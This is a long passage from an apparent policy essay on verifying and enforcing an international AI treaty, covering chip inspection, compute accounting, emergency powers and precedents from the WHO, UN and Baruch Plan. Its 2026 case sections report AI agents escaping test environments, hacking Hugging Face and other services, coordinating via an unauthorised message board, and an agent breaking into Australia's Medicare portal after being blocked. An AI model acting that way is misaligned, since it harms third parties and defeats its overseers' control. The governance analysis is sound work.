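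Inspectors need not examine every chip. Suppose a company declares 32,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. If inspectors check *n* serial numbers at random, their chance of hitting at least one missing chip is:

*chance of detection = 1 − 0.99^n*

A sample of 100 chips gives inspectors a 63% chance of detection, and a sample of 300 gives them 95%. These figures hold only if inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included filling a site with non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers, and one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the identity of everyone who shows them round and confirm that the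 equipment works. The strongest test is to authenticate a powered-on chip using the secret key that its manufacturer built into it.

Between visits, the body could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends a message, and the chip signs an answer with its key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 km away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing a version, and a bill that would require location checks on exported chips passed a US House committee unanimously in March 2026. But a fast private cable can make a distant chip seem closer than it is, and anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

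A cruder alternative is to require the owner to deliver a randomly chosen chip to a nearby office for checking within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald have American embassies in mind, but an international body could use its own regional offices. Data centres already replace faulty chips routinely, so an occasional request should not disrupt them much.

### What were the chips doing?

A company could keep every chip at its declared location and still use some of them for a prohibited run. Cloud providers already record which customers use which chips and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports 95% accuracy in one set of tests. Those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the method on users who disguise their work.

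*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more thorough approach called compute accounting. The data centre logs what its chips do. Auditors verify as much of the log as they can, then assess whether the chip-hours they cannot explain would be enough for a violation.

How well an audit can verify compliance depends heavily on the size of the compute limit. If an auditor has accounted for 99% of the chip-hours in a 10^26 FLOP training run, the remaining 1% could hide a run of 10^24 FLOP, but not one of 10^25. Large plutonium plants have the same difficulty, because a small percentage of a large total can still be a significant amount.

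A dishonest developer could also understate how efficiently its chips work. If it declares 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip but achieves 10% more, it can perform an extra 10^25 FLOP without using any undeclared chip-hours. Baker and colleagues list estimating a data centre's best possible efficiency among the unsolved research problems.

Auditors could check whether a training log is accurate by repeating parts of the training. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training. The auditors choose a few intervals at random, start from the snapshot at the beginning of each, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. They can then compare a digital fingerprint of the final weights with that of the model the safety institute tested, in case the developer gave the institute a safer one. Researchers have described how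 these checks might work but have not yet shown that they would catch a skilled cheater.

The most ambitious proposals put the meter in or beside the chip. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, places a secure processor next to the AI chip inside a casing that erases its keys if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A government with a good laboratory could probably break into a few such devices. Ansari argues this would be tolerable because attacking thousands of chips one by one is impractical and inspectors could look for the damage. A flaw planted at the factory would be far more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run.

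### Would audits leak secrets?

An inspector could copy a model that a developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on. Governments will also worry about revealing military work. They could reasonably refuse to join if an audit gave foreign experts free access to either the models or the military work.

Most of the proposed remedies let auditors get answers without taking the underlying material away. Testers can work inside the developer's building on computers that never connect to the internet. For repeated training, Scher and Thiergart suggest a "mutually trusted" data centre, which both sides have examined closely enough to believe it will not leak. Some chips can also create a sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals only the result. According to Ansari, the versions now on AI chips do not work across many chips at once, so they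 could protect a small test but not a frontier training run.

Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would keep inspectors out of ordinary businesses and universities. They also warn that monitoring tools can concentrate power, especially if the same device can switch chips off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. These protections are sensible, but Ansari is right that perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict. The treaty's drafters will have to decide which secrets an auditor may see and which penalties apply if one leaks.

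### Is anything missing?

The difficulty of finding an undeclared training run depends mostly on how many chips it needs. An Nvidia H100 spends much of its time during training waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its top speed. This gives:

*chips needed = training compute ÷ (4 × 10^14 × seconds of training)*

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The power figures below are based on one kilowatt per chip.

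| Size of the run | Chips for 90 days | Power for 90 days | Chips if the run takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | 7,900 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2 megawatts | 790 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.32 megawatts | 79 |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape outside notice. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the one study the paper relies on, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts.

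A 10^26 run in 90 days is therefore large enough to see from space, but a 10^24 run would fit in three or four containers, which is a serious problem for the MIRI draft's 10^24 ban. The draft's 16-chip rule is even harder to police by satellite, because 16 chips use no more power than a few electric ovens. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and owners who come forward.

Higher limits can also be evaded. Someone willing to wait a year could complete a 10^26 run with 7,900 chips, too few for satellites to detect reliably. A developer could also divide the work among many small sites. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, although those models were small and the method may not keep up with the frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government could disguise a site, and they do not rule out a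 hidden one with as many as 100,000 chips.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips instead of searching for the buildings that house them. A registry would record each new chip at the factory, every later sale, and its eventual destruction. This should work well for new chips, since only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

Chips already sold are the larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest but might leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for thirty training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, although nobody suggests that one owner has them all.

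Smuggling would add to the gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an American case in which a network used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At around $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. In 90 days, they could complete only a sixth of a 10^26 FLOP training run, but sixteen runs of 10^24 FLOP.

People may reveal violations that satellites and registries miss. A large secret project needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom could report it. Baker and colleagues propose giving staff a private channel for reporting treaty violations to inspectors, and letting inspectors interview employees and compare their answers. Governments would also share intelligence, as they do with the IAEA. These methods need little new technology. But a state can choose loyal staff and threaten the others, and a 320-chip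 site might need only a handful of people.

### What is ready?

The table combines the assessments by Ansari, Avellar and Grunewald, Baker and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten, and Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Declared chips are present and working | Ready |
| Whistleblowing and interviews | Staff know of a violation | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effect |
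| National intelligence | Hidden sites or false declarations | In use, but hard for other states to check |
| Satellite images | A large data centre exists | Ready above about 10 megawatts |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Location checks by signal delay | A chip is near its declared site | About a year away in simple versions |
| Recognising training from power and network data | Chips are training a model | Ready for honest users only |
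| Repeating parts of a training run | The log is accurate | Needs research |
| Tamper-proof sensors and network monitors | Chips did only the declared work | Needs research |
| Meters inside chips | How much computing each chip did | 18 months to four years of development, then about four years to spread |

Ansari finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are generally the least mature. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of work, but point out that access can often replace technology. If inspectors can live at a data centre, install cameras and switch off any chips they cannot verify, they don't need a perfect meter. A treaty signed soon would have to be very intrusive, and governments might accept one more readily after engineers had built less intrusive tools. The drawback of waiting is that chip-making may spread to more countries in the meantime.

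Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic that states could eventually verify an agreement, but their conclusion covers only projects that use thousands of chips. It therefore gives little reason to think that a limit of 10^24 could be enforced.

### One training run, from notice to report

The following case is an illustration, with a fictional company and deadlines that no treaty yet contains.

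A company plans a 10^26 FLOP run on 32,000 chips. Sixty days before the run starts, the company gives its national regulator the location, the planned compute, the chips' serial numbers and a security plan. The regulator checks the details and sends a declaration to the body. The secretariat compares the serial numbers with the chip registry and finds that 40 of the chips are registered in another country. The company shows that it bought them from a reseller who never reported the sale.

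A month before training starts, inspectors from countries with no frontier developers visit the site. They check 300 randomly chosen chips, switch on the servers that hold them, and install power meters and cameras. An accredited firm audits the company's security and finds that 25 former contractors still have access to the system that will store the model's weights, so the company must close their accounts before training begins. A second firm interviews employees and asks who could halt the run overnight.

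Halfway through training, the national AI safety institute tests a copy of the model inside the company's building, with an observer from another country's institute present. The model has become better at helping novices with laboratory work but is still under the agreed limit. Training continues, and the national institute brings its next test forward by two weeks.

When the run ends, the auditors check how the company used its chips. The company had 32,000 chips for 100 days, or 3.2 million chip-days. The declared run used 2.88 million, and repairs, tests and idle time explain another 288,000. The remaining 32,000 chip-days would have been enough for a secret run of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Power readings show that most of the chips behind this gap were switched off, which leaves 3,000 chip-days unexplained, or about 10^23 FLOP. The auditors also repeat a few short stretches of the training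 in a data centre that both sides trust. With present methods, this would probably expose a careless forgery but might not expose an expert one.

The audit report has a confidential part for the director-general and security-cleared experts, and a short public part. The public part gives the verified compute, the result of each audit and the amount of compute the auditors could not explain. It records that the company has closed the contractors' accounts. It also contains a finding against the regulator, which has six months to make resellers report their sales.

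## What could the body do in an emergency, and when would those powers end?

Between scheduled audits, a model could escape from a test or turn out to be dangerous after release, so drafters have looked for ways to let somebody act within hours or days. In the usual legal sense, an authority holds emergency powers only after it declares an emergency, and only for a set time. Few of the powers in the AI drafts fit that description. Most would be permanent, and only one has a fixed end date.

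### Four powers in the drafts

The mildest power is to demand information. Under Miotti's draft treaty, governments and civilian developers would have to report evidence of dangerous AI development. Governments would set up a hotline between national leaders and a similar channel for civilian developers.

Each government would also have to write an emergency plan and test it regularly. The tests would show whether the government can stop a training run before or just after it crosses the compute limit, and whether it can cut off customers' access to a dangerous model. The body would have no police, so someone in the developer's own country would have to take these steps.

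In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical staff could pause a single training run, or every run of the same kind, until they thought it safe to continue. Nobody would need to declare an emergency, and the pause would have no set end date. It would cover training but not models already in use, although the staff could have chips switched off if they could not verify what the chips were doing.

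The same draft contains the only power with a time limit. The director-general could immediately change the compute thresholds, the number of chips an owner may keep outside a monitored facility, or the boundaries of restricted research. The only condition is that "inaction poses a security risk". The change would last thirty days and then need the Executive Council's approval to continue, so at first either the United States or China could end it.

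If a researcher published a method that cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, the director-general could lower the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day, before anyone had used the method. The council would then have a month to study it. This is a sensible use of a temporary power, but the provision does not require the director-general to publish any evidence or forbid reissuing the same change on day 31. Council members also have a general veto over the technical staff's decisions, so it is unclear whether a single member could block an emergency change on its first day.

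The fourth power is to send inspectors at short notice. Under the MIRI draft, a host would have 24 hours to let them in, compared with up to 108 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the meantime, officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own data centres, which a host has no right to do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

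| Power | Who decides | On what evidence | Who must obey | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of dangers (Miotti) | Nobody, because the duty is permanent | Any evidence of dangerous AI development | Governments and civilian developers | Never |
| Withdrawal of a model in use (Miotti) | Each government, under its own plan | Not specified | Developers in that country | Not specified |
| Pause in training (Scher and colleagues) | The technical staff | Worrying capabilities or behaviour in a monitored run | The developer and its government | When the staff judge the run safe |
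| Change of thresholds (Scher and colleagues) | The director-general | Inaction would pose a security risk | All members | After 30 days, unless the council approves |
| Inspection at short notice (Scher and colleagues) | The council, by consensus | Credible information about dangerous AI activities | The host, within 24 hours | When the inspection ends |

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

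The WHO has the most developed emergency procedure of any international body. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, set out that procedure. The current text appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

A government must notify the WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Each country keeps a contact point that the WHO can reach at any time. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as doctors or journalists. The government concerned then has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has.

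The director-general decides whether the event is an emergency. The regulations list what to consider, including information from the affected country's government, the scientific evidence, the risk of international spread and the advice of a committee of outside experts. The director-general must consult the affected country, but if they do not agree within 48 hours, the procedure goes ahead without that country's consent. The experts cannot block a declaration either. In July 2022 the director-general declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease, although nine of the 15 committee members who gave a view opposed it.

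After declaring an emergency, the director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers. These expire after three months, but the director-general can extend them for up to three months at a time.

The WHO's recommendations under the International Health Regulations are not binding. Early in the Covid pandemic, many governments closed their borders against the WHO's advice, and the WHO did not penalize them. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) points out that the regulations also contain no system for monitoring how each country responds to the advice. One proposal for the 2024 amendments would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of these recommendations, but the final text kept it.

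An AI body with only the WHO's powers could still be useful. A government that did not know how to respond to an escaped model might welcome its advice, and a public declaration would put pressure on the developer. But the body could not stop a training run that a government wanted to continue.

### Binding orders and the veto

Unlike the WHO, the UN Security Council can bind every state, but it needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. The United States and China both have a veto, so the Council could order a pause at a Canadian or Indian company more easily than at an American or Chinese one.

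The Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of frontier AI on 23 September 2026. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that France argued AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". After that, the United States seems very unlikely to vote for a binding order against an American developer.

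Vetoes can also keep an emergency measure going. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 without an end date, so lifting them required a new resolution that any permanent member could block. They lasted until 2003. If the sanctions had expired each year unless renewed, a single veto would have ended them. Drafters of an AI treaty therefore have to decide whether the council must vote to continue a measure or vote to stop it, and that choice may matter more than the size of the majority required. If a pause has no end date, as in the MIRI draft, those who want it to stop have to win support for ending it.

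### June 2026: two models offline for 18 days

Three cases from 2026 help show what an international emergency power might change. In the first, a government acted quickly on evidence that outsiders could not check.

On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the order to a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards. The order came within about a day of that warning. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

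The legal basis was doubtful because the government relied on export control law, and software does not leave the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. A customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June. Many people also suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. Without relying on that theory, Rasser objects that the United States had no trusted procedure for testing the claim or choosing a proportionate remedy, and he wants Congress to create an agency with procedures for both.

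An international body could have independently checked the evidence behind the order, though it probably could not have prevented the order itself, since governments rarely give up the right to control their own exports. A treaty might require any government that cuts off foreign users from a model to send the body its evidence within 24 hours. The body's testers could then try to reproduce the attack, which should take days rather than weeks if Amazon's researchers could describe what they did. If the attack worked, the testers could recommend a narrower remedy, such as blocking certain kinds of request while Anthropic repaired the safeguards. If it failed, Anthropic and the foreign governments whose citizens had lost access would have had evidence to show a court.

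The case also shows the risk of giving the body itself the power to withdraw models. A director-general who depended on American money and goodwill might have approved the same order on the same thin evidence, and the order would then have looked neutral. Rasser argues that his proposed agency should apply one procedure to every developer whose models raise comparable questions. An international body would need the same rule, because an unexplained order against one company will look like a favour to its rivals.

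### July 2026: the breach of Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face reported a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models had caused it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The models had not yet been released to the public. Moon's *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (2026) reported that by 29 July OpenAI had found that the models had broken into other services too. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that the UN's scientific panel on AI later described how a group of agents had left their testing environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

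The public therefore learned of the breach from the victim before it learned the cause from the developer. A duty to notify the body within 24 hours could have shortened that gap and warned other services earlier. To be useful, the duty would have to apply as soon as a developer learned that a model had left its test environment. If it applied only after proof of damage, the developer would investigate in private during the days when a warning would help most.

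This is also the clearest of the three cases for a pause. The body could have ordered OpenAI to stop testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models on any computer with a route to the internet until outside experts had checked the repairs. Such an order would have done little harm, because customers would have lost nothing they already had, but it would still have come after the first break-in. Some AI emergencies may be over within hours, so developers have to be able to stop their own models without waiting for instructions. The regular tests that Miotti proposes would be a good way to find out whether they can.

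### The Medicare breach and its 92 days

Australia's case was slower. On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. After several websites blocked it, the model broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. In *Press conference* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual, but that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it.

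Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents the government gave to parliament. All the dates in the table are Australian.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
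| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber officials have been told | 92 |

A rule like the WHO's would have helped with the second half of this. If OpenAI had sent its notice within 24 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have learned of it four weeks sooner. Sending the notice to a contact point staffed at all hours might have saved another week. The developer should also have to notify the body and the affected country at the same time, since going through the US government could add days. A two-country arrangement, such as the deal on AI incidents that the United States and China made in September, would not have covered Australia.

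But the longest delay came before OpenAI found the breach, which it did only through a later review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A 24-hour reporting deadline would still have left up to 54 days without a report, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The treaty would need a separate duty to monitor agents while they work. It could also let the body order a search of past records after a serious incident. A search ordered in July after the Hugging Face breach, with a two-week deadline, might have uncovered the Medicare breach before August.

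This breach was far from a catastrophe, and some governments would rightly object to treating it as an emergency that justified a pause or an inspection. It still warranted a notice, which is much less burdensome, because an agent that breaks into a government computer after meeting a few obstacles is early evidence about loss of control, one of the risks the treaty exists to prevent. The bar for notifying the body should therefore be much lower than the bar for declaring an emergency.

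### Making each renewal harder

An end date does little to limit emergency powers if the same people can keep extending it. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, the American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed making extensions progressively harder to pass. A president could act alone for only a week or two, until the legislature met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

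Ackerman called this a supermajoritarian escalator. A government can easily win a simple majority right after an attack, when it is most popular. Six months later, his proposal would require the government to convince many of its opponents, who have the strongest reasons to look for abuse. He also wanted opposition members to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and each later one needs 60%.

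On a council of 35 members, the size of the IAEA's board, the rule would work like this:

| Period of the emergency | Share of votes needed | Votes out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | More than half | 18 |
| Third and fourth months | 60% | 21 |
| Fifth and sixth months | 70% | 25 |
| Each later period of two months | 80% | 28 |

The rule needs a large enough council. The first council in the MIRI draft has two members who must both agree, so the required majority cannot be raised any further.

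A more serious difficulty is that the danger may outlast political agreement. From the seventh month, eight of the 35 members could end the emergency, and a developer's home government might well find seven others to vote with it. A model that can design a pathogen is as dangerous in the seventh month as in the first. Ackerman had in mind threats that fade or that ordinary law can absorb, so an AI treaty would need a way to bring the danger under its ordinary rules. Six months should be enough to change a threshold or a licensing condition through the treaty's normal procedure, after which the emergency measure would no longer be needed. If members refused to make that change, they would at least have to do so openly.

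### Do international bodies give the powers back?

In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen studied six cases in which the Security Council, the European Union or the WHO took on exceptional powers during a crisis. In some cases, the powers became a normal part of the organisation's authority, which he calls a ratchet. In others, a backlash reversed or limited them, which he calls a rollback.

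During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the WHO advised travellers to avoid places such as Toronto and Hong Kong and publicly criticised China's secrecy, though its rules gave it no clear authority to do either. Most people thought it had done well, and in 2005 member states wrote much of this new role into the International Health Regulations. In 2009 the WHO declared a swine flu pandemic that proved milder than many had feared. Critics accused it of exaggerating the threat and complained that it had kept the names of its expert advisers secret. It then became more open about its advisers and more cautious in its pandemic guidance.

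According to Kreuder-Sonnen, powers lasted when their defenders could present them as proportionate to the threat, and shrank when critics could show that they were excessive. He found that this explained the results better than the organisation's formal rules or the relative power of its members. He studied only six cases, and none of the organisations had an escalating majority, so the finding does not show that Ackerman's rule would fail. It does suggest that a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, will not be enough by itself. Critics also need the evidence behind each order to argue that it went too far.

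Polio shows how emergency measures can outlast their time limit. The WHO declared the spread of poliovirus an emergency on 5 May 2014 and asked its expert committee to reassess it every three months. The committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026, and the director-general extended the temporary recommendations again, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. Under the WHO's regulations, such recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual assembly after the emergency began. Read literally, that rule would have ended the polio recommendations in 2015. Perhaps each review counts as a new finding, but the limit has had no visible effect for eleven years.

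Calling the long polio emergency an abuse would be unfair, because polio is still spreading, the advice is not binding, and the experts themselves acknowledged concern about the emergency's length in 2023. A binding order to an AI company could last just as long for equally respectable reasons, with far more serious consequences. An AI treaty should therefore count its time limit from the first declaration and allow a new declaration only on new evidence.

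The WHO can also end an emergency while the risk remains. Within a few months of closing the Covid and mpox emergencies in May 2023, it replaced the temporary recommendations with standing recommendations, which do not require an emergency. Nannini and Burci explain that a separate expert committee must review standing recommendations and the director-general must submit them to the assembly of member states. An AI body could copy this procedure for a danger that turned out to be permanent, but the assembly should have to approve the change, not merely consider it. Otherwise, the body could turn any temporary power into a lasting one.

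### Acting too early and acting too late

The cost of a pause depends on its length, so a short one needs less evidence than a long one:

*lowest probability of danger that justifies a pause = cost of the pause ÷ harm it would prevent*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that withdrawing a widely used model costs its customers and developer $50 million a day, and that the feared attack would cause $100 billion of damage. An 18-day withdrawal would cost $900 million, so it would be worthwhile if it had more than a 0.9% chance of preventing the attack. A three-day withdrawal would need more than a 0.15% chance. But if the imagined harm is large enough, a tiny probability can justify any order, including one with a political motive. A treaty therefore has to specify how much risk is too much and what counts as evidence, such as a test result that a second team has reproduced.

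False alarms also make later delays more likely. The WHO waited until August 2014 to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, more than four months after it had reported the outbreak, and some critics thought the complaints about its response to swine flu had made it timid. An AI body that withdrew a popular model after a false alarm might similarly hesitate to withdraw a dangerous one later.

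If the body can only declare a full emergency or none at all, false alarms and missed emergencies both do more harm. Several countries, including the United States, wanted the International Health Regulations to include intermediate alerts. The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", but no lower one.

An AI treaty could give the body emergency powers that increase in steps. The duty to report incidents would be permanent and would not depend on a declaration of emergency. The director-general could order a pause or an inspection for 72 hours on credible evidence, and would have to give that evidence to the developer and its government within the first day. Neither could veto the order during the 72 hours. A majority of the council could then extend it to thirty days if a second team had confirmed the danger, and each further month would need a larger majority. The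 director-general would publish a report on every order, leaving out dangerous technical details, so that the people who decide on reappointment could see any run of false alarms.

The United States and China might reject even a 72-hour pause if they couldn't veto it. They could reasonably fear that a rival would use a false report to stall an important training run, although three days would be a short delay in a three-month run. If drafters had to compromise, they could let the host government refuse the pause but not the inspection, so that inspectors could at least inform other members of the risk if the run continued.

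The body could not handle some emergencies with any of these powers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a pause would affect only the companies that offer the model as a service, and anyone else with a copy could keep using it. For open models, the body would have to act before release, when the evidence is weakest and a false alarm is most likely.

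## Should the body own AI companies or direct research?

Companies and governments would still control AI projects under a body that only inspects, tests and occasionally pauses them. In 1946 the United States proposed to go much further with nuclear energy by creating an international authority that would own or run everything dangerous, so that inspectors would have far less to do. Several proposals apply the same idea to AI.

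### The plan to own the atom

In January 1946 an American government committee asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. One was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) describes how the consultants first tried to design a good inspection system. By March they had unanimously concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard.

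Much of the work needed for nuclear power is also needed for a bomb, so inspectors would often have to judge a government's intentions. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Few first-rate scientists would want the job, which would be "largely policing and auditing". Inspectors would also fall behind the technology, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants concluded that the controllers had to know as much as the operators, and would have to do their own research to keep up.

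They considered national rivalry an even greater obstacle. As long as countries ran their own dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to start a secret programme.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would take over the dangerous activities and leave the rest to countries and companies. The report uses uranium ore as an example. If only the authority may own ore, any other mine is itself a violation, so inspectors don't have to find out what each country does with its ore, as they would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes.

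The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American government's version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the authority "managerial control or ownership" of all potentially dangerous atomic activities and the power to license the others. Only the authority may study atomic explosives, because only the best-informed agency could tell which activities were dangerous. Its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world. Baruch admitted that a government might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of those plants.

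The plan failed largely over who had to give something up first. The United States would stop making bombs only once the control system was working, and the committee that forwarded the consultants' report let the US government decide when. Days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow (Smith, 1946), he wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto over punishments.

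The Baruch Plan might have failed even if it had been better drafted. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949.

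An international AI laboratory would face the same dispute over timing. If American companies kept training frontier models while the laboratory was being set up, China would have to trust that those companies would eventually stop. If the companies stopped immediately, the United States would give up its lead before it knew whether the laboratory worked.

### What survived of international ownership

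The IAEA's Statute of 1957 kept some of Baruch's ideas in a much weaker form. It lets the agency hold nuclear material, build its own facilities, assist research into peaceful uses, and require countries to deposit surplus fissile material with it. But suppliers preferred to sell directly to customers, so the agency never became the world's main store of nuclear material.

The IAEA owns a small reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which received its first fuel in 2019. The reserve holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor. A country can buy from it if its normal supply has broken down for reasons other than price, provided that it has a full safeguards agreement and the IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material. The reserve is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

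Under its 1957 treaty, Euratom, the European nuclear community, owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian industries. The treaty exempts material for defence. Whoever lawfully holds the material Euratom owns has an unlimited right to use it, so a utility can run its reactor much as if it owned the fuel. A body that held legal title to every frontier model on the same terms would gain very little control over what companies did with them.

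The fuel reserve is a more useful precedent. Without training any models itself, a body could hold tested copies of existing ones, or rent computing power, for countries that lost access through no fault of their own, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026.

### A regulator that builds nothing

The simplest design bars the body from owning AI companies or building models. Its great advantage is that the body has nothing to gain from a lenient decision. If the body owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, to use invented figures, a pause that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the body $5 billion, about ten times the IAEA's regular annual budget. Even an honest director-general would struggle to convince the company's rivals that the stake had not influenced the decision.

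A regulator that builds no AI systems also costs less, and it has no frontier model for spies to steal or a powerful member to take over. Critics who fear that a treaty will concentrate power should prefer it to the alternatives.

The 1946 consultants would have objected that the body's inspectors would soon be out of date. The objection is probably stronger for AI than for nuclear energy, because training methods change within months and companies keep the best ones secret. Hiring people from the companies would help for a while, but their knowledge would also become outdated.

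### A regulator with its own safety research

Allowing the body to do safety research would meet much of that objection. Its scientists could develop better tests, study how models represent information internally and look for ways to detect hidden training runs. The IAEA similarly has laboratories near Vienna that analyse inspectors' samples, and such analysis exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the technical staff would lead work on better tools for monitoring chips.

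Safety research can also make models more capable. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the example of researchers trying to make AI safer by getting the same performance from smaller models that people understand better. If the method leaked, somebody could apply it to the largest models and get a much more powerful system. The body would need to review its own results before publishing them, and companies would reasonably ask who oversaw that review.

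A body that directed research would also tend to favour its own methods. If it had spent five years developing one way of monitoring models, it might be slow to approve a developer's better one. This is a conflict of interest, but a much milder one than owning shares.

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a shared AI laboratory. Its two dozen or so member states pay for machines that none of them would build alone, and scientists from many more countries use them. The strongest argument for an AI equivalent is that governments would learn about frontier models first-hand, without depending on companies, and smaller countries would share in the work.

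Cost used to be another strong argument. In 2024 Belfield projected that a training run in 2030 could take 2×10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hardly any company could afford that alone. But many of the strongest models of 2026 took far less compute than people had assumed, so a few companies may be able to stay at the frontier without help for longer than Belfield expected.

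An AI laboratory under the treaty would have to be much more secretive than CERN, whose founding convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. If the laboratory published a dangerous model, it would spread the danger the treaty exists to contain.

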